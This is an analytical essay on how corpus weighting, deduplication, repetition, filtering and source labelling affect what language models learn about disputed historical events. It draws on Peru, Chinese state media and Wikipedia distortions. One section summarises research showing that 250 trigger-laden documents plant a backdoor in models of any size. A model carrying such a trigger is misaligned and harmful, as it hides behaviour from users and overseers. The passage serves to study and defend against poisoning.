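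| | Shining Path | State | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| On record in 2003 | 9,243 | 11,564 | 24,692 |
| Ball and colleagues, 2003 | 31,331 | 20,458 | 69,280 |
| Rendon, 2019 | 18,341 | more than the Shining Path | about 48,000 |
| On record with the ministry's list | 17,687 | 12,901 | 34,962 |
| Manrique-Vallier and colleagues, conservative | 33,736 | 22,331 | 58,234 |
| Manrique-Vallier and colleagues, diffuse | 34,267 | 29,391 | 65,958 |
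| *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods* | 13,313 | 20,756 | 68,874 |

The figure of 13,313 is too low to include everyone the Shining Path killed, because the lists had named 17,687 of its victims by 2019. The unidentified group is large enough to make up the shortfall, and also large enough that either party could have killed more people. The evidence as a whole suggests that the Shining Path did, mainly because the ministry's list documents so many of its killings and only the reanalysis uses that list to estimate the total. However, the reanalysis team was checking its own earlier conclusion, so a seven-list estimate by someone else would be more convincing.

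### Weights need a theory of the missing records

The comparison with training data is only an analogy, because there is in principle a true total of victims to estimate but no correct number of documents about Crimea that a corpus should contain. Capture-recapture would also be hard to apply to web corpora, because many draw on the same crawl and so are not independent lists.

But anyone who weights documents to make up for missing ones faces the same problem as the commission. For each recorded death to stand for the right number of actual deaths in 2003, each Shining Path record would have needed a weight of 3.4 and each state record a weight of 1.8, based on the commission's estimates. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* gives estimates that imply weights of 1.4 and 1.8, leaving aside the unidentified deaths. Both sets of weights come from the same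 24,692 records, but the first makes the larger correction for Shining Path's victims and the second for the state's.

A simpler rule, such as giving extra weight to killings by whichever side has fewer on record, also assumes a reason for the imbalance. In Peru it would have moved the count in the direction the commission thought right, because human rights groups had recorded few of the Shining Path's killings. In Guatemala, El Salvador and Argentina, according to Manrique-Vallier and colleagues, state agents were responsible for twenty or thirty times as much violence as the guerrillas. There would be few records of the guerrillas' victims in those countries mainly because the guerrillas killed few people, so the same rule would exaggerate their share of the killing.

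To choose between these explanations, someone has to find out who collected the records, whom they asked, and who was afraid to answer. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise statisticians to publish no estimate if they can't justify an assumption about the people missing from every list. But a developer training a model can't avoid choosing how to weight the documents, because using each one once is also a choice.

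## Changing the weights of a training corpus

A developer who wanted to rebalance a real corpus could start with the Chinese part of CulturaX, the public collection of web text in which Waight and colleagues found state-scripted news. There, documents that share text with state-coordinated articles outnumber pages from the Chinese Wikipedia site by about 41 to one. To give the two groups equal weight in the frequency-matching formula, the developer would change either the number of documents in each group or the number of times the model sees each document.

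### Removing copies

Removing duplicates is the obvious first step, and *CulturaX* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) had already done it. The Chinese portion started with 444 million documents. Cleaning rules, such as a limit on repeated words, cut these to about 258 million, and removing duplicates left 219 million. The ratio of 41 to one describes the corpus after both steps.

Their software compared documents by their sequences of five words. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of sequences in two documents, the similarity is

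$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

and the software treated a pair as duplicates at about 0.8 or above. Two pages with 500 different sequences each would have to share 445 of them. Waight and colleagues counted a match at only 100. A page that combines a scripted article with advertisements and two other stories therefore stays in the corpus. So does a lightly edited copy, because each changed word breaks up to five sequences, and a dozen well-spaced changes would be enough to get a 500-word article past the filter.

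Deduplication still helps because it can reduce 30 newspapers' identical copies of a script to one document while keeping all 30 accounts from witnesses who each wrote their own. But it can also delete the original instead of the copy. Waight and colleagues point out that some Wikipedia articles may not appear in CulturaX under their Wikipedia URLs because another site had copied them.

Nguyen and colleagues removed duplicates within each language separately, so a press release published in ten languages still counts ten times. They skipped this step for languages with no more than 100,000 documents, about half of the 167, to avoid shrinking them further. Skipping those languages was a deliberate choice of weights, though they removed duplicates elsewhere mainly because repeated text makes models memorise more and generalise less.

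### Forty-one passes through Wikipedia

The model would have to see each Wikipedia page 41 times to match the state-coordinated documents by repetition alone. Adding missing pages would be better. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the project's website, lists 141.1 million documents with usable web addresses, which implies that only about 57,000 come from Chinese Wikipedia. The full Chinese Wikipedia had 1,384,748 documents when Waight and colleagues collected it, and 745,640 after they removed short ones and those not in simplified characters. If all 745,640 were in the corpus, the 3.1 million state-matching documents would outnumber them by about four to one, and four passes would be enough.

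The difference between four passes and 41 is large. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of different sizes for between one and 16 passes over the same text. For each run they worked out how much fresh text would have produced the same average penalty on text the model had never seen. If $U$ is the number of different tokens, $D$ the total number including repeats, and $U_{\text{eq}}$ the equivalent amount of fresh text, the value of a repeated token is

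$$\eta=\frac{U_{\text{eq}}-U}{D-U}.$$

For example, if five passes over one billion tokens work as well as one pass over three billion different tokens, $\eta$ is (3 − 1)/(5 − 1), or one half.

A second pass over the same text was worth nearly as much as fresh text. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes when the model trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. The fitted formula for the number of passes at which this happens is $2.7(D/N)^{0.24}$, where $D/N$ is the number of tokens per parameter. It would reach 41 passes only at about 84,000 tokens per parameter, far outside the tested range.

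The best number of repeats also depends on model size. With one billion unique tokens, a model with 127 million parameters did best after about 15 passes, and one with two billion parameters did best after fewer than four. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, also found that the best number changes with size. When they cut the repeats of a specialised collection from 16 to eight, a model with 520 million parameters improved, even though it trained on less text.

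The half-value rule comes from repeating an entire corpus, but the Wikipedia pages would make up only about 1.6 per cent of the Chinese documents, even after 41 passes. In tests of up to 32 repeats, Chai and Xiong found that repeating only part of the data did about a quarter of the harm their whole-corpus formula implied, though it was always worse than using fresh text.

In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that repeated documents did the most harm at an intermediate number of repeats. They always gave repeated documents 10 per cent of the training tokens, but varied whether these were many documents repeated a few times or a few documents repeated many times. At 344 million parameters, the harm peaked at roughly 100 to 150 repeats, where the model did only as well as one trained on fresh text with 67 per cent of the computing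 power. The most harmful number of repeats fell as models grew. Extending their fitted curve gives about 41 repeats for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, but that model would be nearly four times the size of the largest they trained, and Wikipedia's share of the tokens would be much smaller than 10 per cent.

So 41 passes probably wouldn't ruin a large model, but the later passes would teach it little. These studies all measured how well a model predicts unseen text. A document that no longer improves those predictions might still change the model's answers about disputed events by making one claim more likely than another. In fine-tuning experiments by Slocum and colleagues, repetition helped to instil plausible false claims.

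If a developer repeats documents, it should at least spread the copies out. When Chai and Xiong showed each block of text several times in a row instead of once per pass, the penalty on unseen text rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Shuffling the blocks within each pass changed the penalty by less than 0.01.

Another way to avoid repetition is to keep only one in 41 of the state-matching documents, or about 76,000. Most of these documents share only some passages with state media, so this would also discard a lot of unrelated text. It would give the model less information about what the Chinese government said, which is part of the history. A compromise would be to keep about one in six and show each Wikipedia page about six times.

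### One weight for many questions

Equal totals would not give equal influence on any particular question. Most Wikipedia articles do not dispute anything the Chinese government says, and showing a model 41 copies of an article about a railway station would not change what it believes about a famine. Even among relevant pages, the balance differs by question. In the invented counts below, account A appears in state-matching pages and account B in Wikipedia.

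| Subject | Pages for A | Pages for B | A's share, each page seen once | A's share, Wikipedia seen 41 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader's record | 8,000 | 20 | 99.8% | 91% |
| A famine's death toll | 410 | 10 | 98% | 50% |
| A clash in one village | 5 | 5 | 50% | 2% |

The same weight barely affects the first question, balances the second, and overwhelms one side of the third. To balance all three, the developer would need to know which account each document supports and set a separate weight for each dispute. Dobrovolsky's classifier was used for this labelling only on Crimea, and it left most of the documents unlabelled.

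### Sampling languages

Developers of multilingual models often adjust the weights of whole languages. If language $i$ has $n_i$ tokens, its share of training becomes

$$p_i=\frac{n_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j n_j^{\alpha}}.$$

At $\alpha=1$ each language keeps its natural share, and at $\alpha=0$ all languages get the same share. The table applies the formula to four languages as if the corpus contained no others, using the token counts that Nguyen and colleagues report. The last column assumes that the total amount of training stays the same.

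| Language | Tokens (billions) | Share at α = 1 | Share at α = 0.5 | Passes at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,847 | 74.0% | 52.4% | 0.7 |
| Russian | 737 | 19.2% | 26.7% | 1.4 |
| Chinese | 227 | 5.9% | 14.8% | 2.5 |
| Ukrainian | 38 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 6.1 |

Language sampling is meant to make a model competent in smaller languages without losing too much in the larger ones. The formula does not account for fairness between accounts of the past, but sampling can affect it. Russian has 19 times as many tokens as Ukrainian at $\alpha=1$ and 4.4 times as many at $\alpha=0.5$. Since nearly all the pages that Dobrovolsky's classifier labelled as framing Crimea as Russian are in Russian, lowering $\alpha$ would probably shift the overall balance on Crimea.

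Repeating Chinese text more often would not change the balance within Chinese. Scripted news and Wikipedia would both get 2.5 passes, so their ratio would stay at 41 to one, and state-coordinated text would make up a larger part of the whole corpus. The developer could apply the same formula to sources instead of languages. At $\alpha=0.5$, the ratio would fall to the square root of 41, or 6.4 to one, and each Wikipedia page would need 6.4 passes instead of the 41 needed for equal weight.

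### Learned mixtures

Developers can also let an algorithm choose the weights. DoReMi, an influential method from 2023, trains a small model and gives more weight to the kinds of text on which it lags furthest behind a reference model. It then uses those weights to train a larger model. This protects the worst-predicted category, which is closer to fairness than maximising average performance. But the categories are broad, such as "Wikipedia" or "web pages", so two accounts of a war can fall into the same category and get the same weight.

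Later methods fit curves that relate the mixture to the penalty, or run many small trials and use regression to predict the best mixture. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) explains why small trials can mislead when one source is scarce. Its experiments mixed general web text with WikiText, a set of good Wikipedia articles with only about 117 million tokens. If a run of 10 billion tokens takes 10 per cent from WikiText, the model sees each article between eight and nine times. In a trial one sixteenth as long, it sees only about half of the articles, once each, so the trial does not measure the harm from repetition.

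Zhou and colleagues' estimate of the best proportion of web text for their largest model, which had 1.17 billion parameters, was wrong by 85 percentage points when they based it on a single short trial. When they shrank WikiText by the same factor as the trial, so that its articles repeated as often as they would in the full run, the error fell to 10 points. Without this correction, the best proportion of WikiText also fell as training got longer. A developer who used a short trial to choose the weight of a small archive could therefore set it too high for the full run.

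The resulting mixture also depends on the text that developers choose to score it. Zhou and colleagues looked for the mixture that best predicted unseen text from the scarce source, either WikiText or medical abstracts. If a developer scored mixtures on unseen state news, the same method would presumably give state news more weight.

### Translating and paraphrasing

Instead of showing a model the same testimony 41 times, a developer could translate or paraphrase it. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested how differently such versions affect a model in training. They calculated the direction in which training on each of 1,000 educational web texts would change the model's parameters, and compared it with the direction for the text's translation into Chinese, French or German. In weaker models, the two directions were often no more similar than those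 for two unrelated English texts. They became more similar in stronger models, so a translation behaved more like another copy of the text.

Kazdan and colleagues derive a formula for how many independent examples a set of overlapping texts is worth. For $n$ versions of a single text, it reduces to

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+\rho(n-1)},$$

where $\rho$ measures how far the versions push the model in the same direction, from 0 to 1. If $\rho$ is 0.1, 41 versions are worth about eight independent texts. If it is 0.5, they are worth about two. These values of $\rho$ are only illustrations, and the training runs that Kazdan and colleagues used to check the consequences contained exact copies instead of translations.

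Mass paraphrasing has a similar limit. In a corpus of 44 million model-generated texts, unusually close neighbours became common at about a tenth of the corpus size needed in ordinary web text.

For contested history, translation may help more than this formula implies, because the language of a question affects which texts influence the answer. A Kurdish testimony translated into Turkish could inform answers to questions asked in Turkish. The benefit is probably largest for models that transfer little knowledge between languages, and smaller for strong models that already treat the original and the translation alike.

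Both techniques can distort the historical record. Translation software may soften a survivor's words, and 41 unlabeled paraphrases look like accounts from 41 witnesses. People with a false story can use the same techniques.

### When 250 documents are enough

Far fewer documents can change a model in some circumstances. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing in documents that contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. Models of every size learned from 250 of these documents to produce gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally without it, but the attack failed with 100 documents. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of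 its training tokens.

The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share when Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and when they fine-tuned models to answer harmful requests. This might suggest that an archive of 250 testimonies could influence what a model believes no matter how much official text the corpus contains.

But the trigger phrase is followed by gibberish nearly every time it appears in the corpus, so a model that matches frequencies will give gibberish a probability close to 100 per cent however much other text there is. With a disputed event, other documents use the same names and continue differently. Like the Pravda network's pages, 250 testimonies could dominate the coverage of a massacre that nobody else has described, but not of one with thousands of official documents. The poisoning result therefore applies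 most naturally to obscure events, or to names that only one side uses.

Gibberish is also simpler to learn than an account of who killed whom. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their triggers would survive realistic post-training, and in one of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Slocum and colleagues typically needed thousands of documents to instill a false claim.

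A direct test of reweighting would train copies of one model on the same documents about real disputes, varying only the documents' weights, and then ask each copy about the events in many wordings and languages. The repetition and poisoning experiments measured other things. *When the Wrong Key Wins* is closer to this test because it varied only frequency, but it did not involve a real dispute.

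### Equal weight for whom?

A developer with perfect control over the weights would still have to decide what balance to aim for. Suppose a government says that rebels burned a village, and survivors say the army did it. Of 1,000 documents, 900 give the government's account, 800 in the government's language and 100 in English. The other 100 give the survivors' account, 50 in their language and 50 in English. The government's documents are all based on one army report and two soldiers, while the survivors' documents are based on 40 people who were there.

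| Rule | Government's share |
|---|---|
| Each document counts once | 90% |
| Equal weight per party | 50% |
| Equal weight per language | 56% |
| Equal weight per independent witness | 7% |
| Weight by evidence | Depends on the evidence |

Giving each party equal weight requires someone to decide who the parties are. If a militia allied with the government counts as a third party and repeats the government's account, that account gets two thirds of the weight. The accounts of people who belong to no organised party get no weight.

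Giving each language equal weight is easier to apply but also easy to exploit. The government could translate its report into ten languages in which nobody else has written about the village, which would raise its share from 56 per cent back to 90. The Pravda network already translates its material automatically.

Counting independent witnesses is closest to what a historian does, and extra copies and translations don't change the count. However, it requires a record of where each document came from, which web corpora mostly lack. The count also leaves out the dead and any survivors who may be too frightened to testify, and it depends on whom interviewers approached, as the dispute over Peru's war dead showed. Even a high count may not establish who was responsible, since 40 people who saw a fire may not know who ordered it.

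Weighting by evidence is the only one of these rules that can take account of a forged order or the contents of a mass grave. It also takes the most work, because someone has to judge each event. A government with power over a developer could declare its own version the best supported. Publishing the weights and the reasons for them would at least let outsiders object.

For questions of fact, such as who burned the village, weighting by evidence still seems right, because the other rules can all favor a false account. Giving each party equal weight is easier to defend in disputes over names, where both sides may accept the same facts. But evidence still matters for names such as "genocide" and "annexation", because they have legal definitions that an event may or may not meet.

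### Denial of well-documented atrocities

Equal weight per party would promote denial of atrocities that are beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose a million documents describe a genocide and 1,000 deny it. A model that matched these frequencies would give denial a probability of about 0.1 per cent. Under equal weight, each denial would appear in training 1,000 times as often as each of the other documents, and the probability of denial would rise to 50 per cent. Journalists call this false balance, which means presenting two claims as equally well supported when the evidence strongly favours one. Denial also tends to repeat the same few arguments, which makes it consistent, and Krestnikov's results suggest that training does little to favour the truth over a consistent falsehood that is equally common.

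A defender of equal weight could restrict the rule to disputes that are still open. That would avoid the worst cases, but someone would have to examine the evidence to decide which disputes are open, so the rule would depend on the judgement it was supposed to replace.

Another reply is that the existing proportions can promote denial too. When a state denies a massacre and publishes most of the text about it, equal weight would help the survivors. In the village example, it would cut the government's share from 90 per cent to 50. This is a good argument against leaving the weights alone but a weaker one for equal weight, because if the survivors' account is true, weighting by evidence would also help them and would cut the government's share below 50 per cent.

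A model has to know what deniers claim in order to explain or rebut it, which is the most persuasive argument for weighting accounts equally, but it can learn a claim without giving it half the probability. Developers could instead set a minimum, with enough text for the model to learn each serious account, and then weight the accounts by evidence. Thirty testimonies about a village killing may fall well below that minimum and would get more weight, while a thousand documents of denial may already exceed it, so the rule would not add to them.

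The right minimum is uncertain. In the recall study by Liu and colleagues, the best cut-off between known and unknown facts was almost 300 times as high in Arabic as in Spanish. A minimum for every account would also give extra weight to a hoax that appears on three web pages, so someone would still have to decide which accounts have enough evidence to qualify.

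## Choosing sources by quality

Developers rarely weigh the evidence for each account of an event. It is much easier to judge a document by its source or style, and then keep, drop, favour or label it. Developers train models on Wikipedia articles, and they have also used those articles as examples of good text when building filters for the rest of the web.

### How a filter scores a page

OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 is a typical early example. The company trained a classifier to tell reference texts (Wikipedia, books, and web pages popular on Reddit) from a random sample of Common Crawl. To study its preferences, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description, using 240 million words of each kind of text. For each page, the classifier computes

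$$P(\text{high quality})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1x_1+\dots+w_kx_k)}},$$

where $x_j$ reflects how often a word or short phrase $j$ appears on the page. Training sets the constant $b$ and the weights $w_j$. Phrases typical of the reference texts get positive weights, and phrases typical of the random sample get negative ones. The developer then keeps pages with high scores and drops most of the others.

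The rebuilt filter classified about 92 per cent of new text correctly. But its score only measures how closely a page's wording resembles the reference texts, not whether the page's claims are true.

Some later filters still look for text that resembles Wikipedia. Others use a large language model to score pages for abstract qualities, which takes a lot of computation across a whole corpus, as Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) point out in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. To reduce the computation, the builders of FineWeb-Edu had Llama 3 rate only 450,000 pages, from 0 (not educational) to 5 (highly educational), then trained a small classifier on those ratings to score the rest. Researchers were still training models on FineWeb-Edu in 2025.

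Gururangan and colleagues tested the GPT-3 filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, because a school's location shows roughly how wealthy, educated and urban its community is. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was small. Doubling local home values raised a school's average score by about one percentage point, as did a 14-point rise in the urban share of the county's population. Together, the factors explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools.

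Style and subject also affected the scores. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those with "I", "we" or "you" scored five points lower, other things being equal. Survivors write in the first person more often than ministries do, so a filter like this could favour official statements. However, pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, so the filter might also favour any writing about a war over writing about everyday life.

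A small difference in average scores matters more when the filter is strict. Suppose official statements average 50 points and testimonies 45, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. A cut-off of 50 keeps half of the statements and 40 per cent of the testimonies, so a statement is 1.25 times as likely to be kept. A cut-off of 80 keeps 6.7 per cent of the statements and 4.0 per cent of the testimonies, which makes a statement about 1.7 times as likely to be kept.

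Most important for contested history, Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in quality scores between 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record for facts and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one. A filter based on such scores can remove spam, but it would probably keep state-scripted news, which reads like any other news.

These results describe a filter from 2020, and a filter trained on Llama 3's ratings may score text differently. A direct test would score testimonies and official statements about the same events, in several languages.

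### Holocaust history on English Wikipedia

Wikipedia is a sensible source to favour on most subjects, because editors cite their sources and correct each other's mistakes. These checks work less well when a few persistent editors do most of the writing on a subject. Grabowski and Klein (2023), in *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*, examined 25 English-language articles about the Holocaust in Poland, along with nearly 300 discussion and administrative pages, and interviewed editors. They argue that a small group had spent years defending a version of events that Polish nationalists favour. In their account, the articles exaggerated Polish help for Jews, played down Polish antisemitism, and suggested that Jews were to blame for their own persecution.

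Some were simple factual errors. For 15 years, an article stated that the Germans had killed 200,000 non-Jewish Poles in a giant gas chamber at a camp in Warsaw. This never happened. Another article stated that the Germans had executed thousands of Poles solely for saving Jews. Research from the 1980s and 1990s put the number at about 800, and historians have since lowered it.

Grabowski and Klein name 11 editors, who together wrote 67 per cent of the article on the history of the Jews in Poland and 70 per cent of the one on Naliboki. The tool behind these figures counts all characters, including those in citations and images, so the percentages don't measure how much of an article is wrong.

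Two of the editors objected that the study contained errors and left out relevant facts. Nathan TeBlunthuis weighed their objections in a research column for Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, *The Signpost* (TeBlunthuis, Konieczny and Bayer, 2023, *"Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the Holocaust" in Poland*). He found that some had merit. The study had undercounted academic citations of Richard Lukas, an author it considers unreliable, and it overlooked the editors' many useful contributions, some of which removed distortions. But Klein's corrected counts still supported the original conclusion, and TeBlunthuis judged the errors small beside the evidence that around a dozen editors had helped to establish the distortions. (Konieczny, one of the editors the study criticises, reviewed a different paper in the same column.)

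In The Panther's *Two university professors uncover decade of corruption in Wikipedia's historical accounts*, Klein fears that ChatGPT will spread Wikipedia's errors, but Grabowski and Klein did not test language models, and nobody in this dispute traced an error into a model's answers. Frequency matching suggests how an error could get there. Suppose a false death toll appears in one Wikipedia article and on nine sites that copy it, while 20 independent pages give the correct toll.

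| Treatment of the 30 pages | False toll's share |
|---|---|
| The model sees every page once | 33% |
| The model sees the Wikipedia article four times | 39% |
| The filter also drops half of the 20 independent pages because their style is informal | 57% |

With greedy decoding, the last step changes the model's answer from the correct toll to the false one, though no developer meant to take a side. Correcting the Wikipedia article would help only with later copies of it. The nine other sites might keep the old version, and any corpus that someone had already downloaded would still contain it.

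### The takeover of Croatian Wikipedia

A group of nationalists effectively controlled all of Croatian Wikipedia from 2011 to 2020. Editors had complained about the site's administrators since about 2007. The group consisted of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", according to a report for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia (The Record, *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*).

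An administrator can block other users, so the group could silence critics as well as outwrite them. The group's leader also ran many false accounts, which made his views seem more widely shared. In *Croatian Wikipedia*, Smallbones (2021) describes articles that played down a UN war crimes court's convictions of Croatians and favoured the Nazi-backed state that ruled Croatia during the Second World War.

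Volunteers did most of the work of removing these administrators, and in November 2020 Wikipedia's wider community banned the leader from all its projects. When the Foundation's report came out in June 2021, editors were rewriting articles and people who had left were returning, but the report warned that the banned administrators might come back under new names. It recommended choosing administrators jointly with the other Serbo-Croatian communities and considering a full merger.

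The report partly blamed the 2003 decision to split a shared Serbo-Croatian edition into national ones, which left each with fewer editors and a narrower range of views. That can't be the whole explanation, because *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) notes that the Serbian and Bosnian editions did not suffer the same fate. The paper attributes the difference largely to how each edition governed itself.

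Having editors with different political views still seems to help. TeBlunthuis cites research that found Wikipedia resisted partisan misinformation because editors with opposing politics held each other to the same rules. A developer could therefore judge articles individually instead of trusting the whole site, using Wikipedia's public edit histories to check whether one group wrote most of an article. Few other websites publish this information.

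The risk is probably greatest in smaller languages, where one encyclopedia can supply a large part of the well-edited text. If a developer had trained a Croatian quality filter on Croatian Wikipedia in 2018, the captured articles would have served as its examples of good writing. A filter that only compares phrases might have learned to favour nationalist vocabulary, though it would not have learned the articles' claims.

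### Labelling sources instead of removing them

A developer can also keep a document and tell the model where it came from. Gao and colleagues tested this with a method called MeCo. For the first 90 per cent of pretraining, they put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They applied the training penalty only to the text, so the model did not learn to predict the domains. They left out the domains for the last 10 per cent because users do not normally begin a question with one.

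A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7 per cent on ten standard tests after training on 160 billion tokens of labelled text. A model trained without the labels needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average, so the labels reduced the training text needed by a third. Each result comes from a single training run.

The labels worked equally well when Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string. The labels therefore helped by marking which documents came from the same place, and the model did not need to recognise a reputable name. Similarly, in the experiments with invented outlets, models learned to favour a source with no prior reputation because other documents agreed with it. Gao and colleagues suggest that their model may have learned which groups of documents were useful, or may only have organised the text better, but they did not determine which.

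Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) found the benefit less dependable in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. They added full web addresses to text from FineWeb-Edu. Their model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model's results after 100 billion, but only when each test question followed five worked examples. Without the examples, the two models scored almost the same (46.9 and 46.7 per cent). Labels with FineWeb-Edu's quality scores brought no clear benefit, and combining them with addresses cancelled the addresses' advantage. Fan and colleagues also tried MeCo itself and could not reproduce its gain, possibly because their data, model and testing software differed.

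The length of the prompt seems to matter because a model that is always given labels in training can come to depend on them. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated sequences of symbols from artificial grammars and labelled half of the training sequences with the rules that produced them. They then gave models the start of an unlabelled sequence to complete.

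| Symbols in the prompt | Correct completions, no labels in training | Correct completions, full labels in training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 83% |

Given only five symbols, the model trained with labels could not work out which rules applied. This may be a drawback for questions about history, which are often short, although a few words of ordinary language carry far more information than five artificial symbols.

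None of these three studies tested how models judge disputed claims. The closest test was TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. MeCo scored 38.5 per cent on it, and an ordinary model scored 35.2. Training the ordinary model on more text, or on more strictly selected text, raised its score to 37.8, so the labels' advantage may have little to do with recognising reliable sources.

There is also a reason to expect labels alone not to settle a dispute. If a model matches frequencies, its probability for claim A when the prompt names no source is

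$$P(A)=\sum_s P(s)\,P(A\mid s),$$

where $P(s)$ is the share of relevant documents from source $s$, and $P(A\mid s)$ is how often that source makes the claim. Take the burned village from the comparison of weights, with 900 documents that blame rebels and 100 that blame the army. Labels could help a model learn that the ministry's website blames the rebels and a survivors' website blames the army. But an unlabelled question would still average over the sources and give the ministry's claim 90 per cent.

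A developer could instead add a chosen label to every question. When Gao and colleagues put a trivia site's address before questions, their model scored 7.3 points higher on a common-sense test than it did with the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum. Labels let a model distinguish sources and could help it report who claims what. For the village, however, the developer would still have to decide whether to believe the ministry or the survivors before choosing whose address to add.

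### When the source is in plain sight

A chatbot that searches the web can see the address of each page it reads. *The SMeL Test* measured whether models use this information well. Each document described an invented government agency, crime or disaster in the style of a particular source, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction, and had a matching web address. The models had instructions to ignore untrustworthy sources.

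The test had three tasks. In the first, the only relevant document came from an untrustworthy source, so the right response was to decline to answer. In the second, a good source and a poor one gave different numbers. The third was to write a summary based on a good source and a poor one. The table gives the range of error rates across sources.

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
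| Decline to answer from a poor source | 99–100% | 37–71% | 99–100% |
| Choose between a good and a poor source | 10–34% | 3–29% | 1–28% |
| Keep a poor source out of a summary | 20–79% | 5–67% | 41–87% |

In the second task, OpenAI's o3, which reasons step by step, was wrong at most 8 per cent of the time on 11 of the 12 pairs of sources. But it almost always repeated a number from fan fiction when nothing contradicted it. This resembles a data void, where a poor source has the most influence because it is the only one.

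The models could usually identify the better source, but did not always use it in their answers. In one example with real news articles, Gemini rated a Reuters report as more trustworthy than an article from an unknown source, then answered "I don't know". The models generally made more errors on real articles than on invented ones, possibly because both articles in each pair were written in the style of news.

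These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The test was easier than most historical disputes in one respect, since hardly anyone would rank fan fiction above *Britannica*. In a dispute over history, a ministry, a court and a group of survivors each have a reasonable claim to know what happened.

### Who decides what counts as quality

Each kind of source is more useful for some questions than for others. An army's archive may show what orders it gave, while survivors may be the only people who saw how soldiers carried them out. A criminal court decides whether particular defendants are guilty, so an acquittal does not mean nobody committed the crime. Historians can compare all this evidence, but they depend on what the others recorded and released. A single quality score for each source can't capture these differences.

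Even one government's records can conflict. In 1945, official estimates put Poland's wartime losses at 1.8 million ethnic Poles. The following year, according to Grabowski and Klein, the head of the security apparatus invented a figure of three million so that Polish and Jewish losses would appear equal. Recent estimates are closer to two million. A rule that favoured official documents would include both the 1945 and 1946 figures and offer no way to choose between them.

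Whole institutions are also hard to rate, as Poland's Institute of National Remembrance shows. This state body employs more than 2,500 people, over 400 of them with doctorates, so by most outward signs it is a major research centre. Grabowski and Klein describe its aim as clearing Poland's reputation, and report that most of its noteworthy historians of Polish–Jewish relations resigned or lost their jobs. Yet they cite a book the institute published in 2019 for the lower estimate of how many Poles were killed for helping Jews. A filter that gave the whole institute a single rating would either admit propaganda or exclude that book.

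Grabowski is both an expert on this dispute and a party to it. He has faced a lawsuit from organisations that the study describes as proxies for the Polish government. That is a reason to check the study's claims, many of which can be checked without judging anyone's reputation. For example, Wikipedia credited the courier Jan Karski with carrying Witold Pilecki's report on Auschwitz to the outside world, but Pilecki wrote the report in the summer of 1943, and Karski had left Poland in the autumn of 1942. A reader who knows both dates can reject the claim whatever its source, and a model that reasons step by step presumably could too.

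Experts also disagree about individual authors. TeBlunthuis suggested that Wikipedia should perhaps not cite Lukas's best-known book at all, because its title, *The Forgotten Holocaust*, implies a false equivalence between Polish and Jewish suffering. One reader replied that the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum lists the book in a bibliography, and another answered that a bibliography is not a recommendation. A developer who used the museum's list to select good sources would be taking a side in this argument, perhaps unknowingly.

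Wikipedia's highest panel, the Arbitration Committee, opened a case in response to the study but ruled only on how editors had behaved, not on the history, as Bri (2023) explains in *Final decision in "World War II and the history of Jews in Poland"*. The committee barred two editors accused of distortion from the subject, along with a third who had tried to correct the distortions but had been uncivil. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reports that all three could appeal after a year. Klein criticised the policy of avoiding questions of content. The policy has a practical defence, since 12 volunteers are poorly placed to rule on the history of every country, but it means that civility can count for more than accuracy.

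The committee did set a standard for sources. If an editor removes a source on this subject that is not a peer-reviewed article, an academic book from a reputable publisher or an article from a reputable institution, nobody may restore it without agreement from other editors. This rule is more precise than most quality filters and should keep out a good deal of propaganda. But if an editor deletes a survivor's account that cites a personal website, that account also stays out until others agree to restore it, while the same testimony in an academic book faces no such barrier.

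## Documentation centres in Cambodia, Bosnia and Kosovo

Reweighting and filtering only change how often a model sees existing documents, so they cannot help if nobody has written about a killing. A documentation centre, which collects, checks and preserves records of a conflict or mass violence, can supply some of the missing documents. It can also publish a survivor's account under its own name, and Wikipedia's editors are more likely to accept an institution as a source than a personal website.

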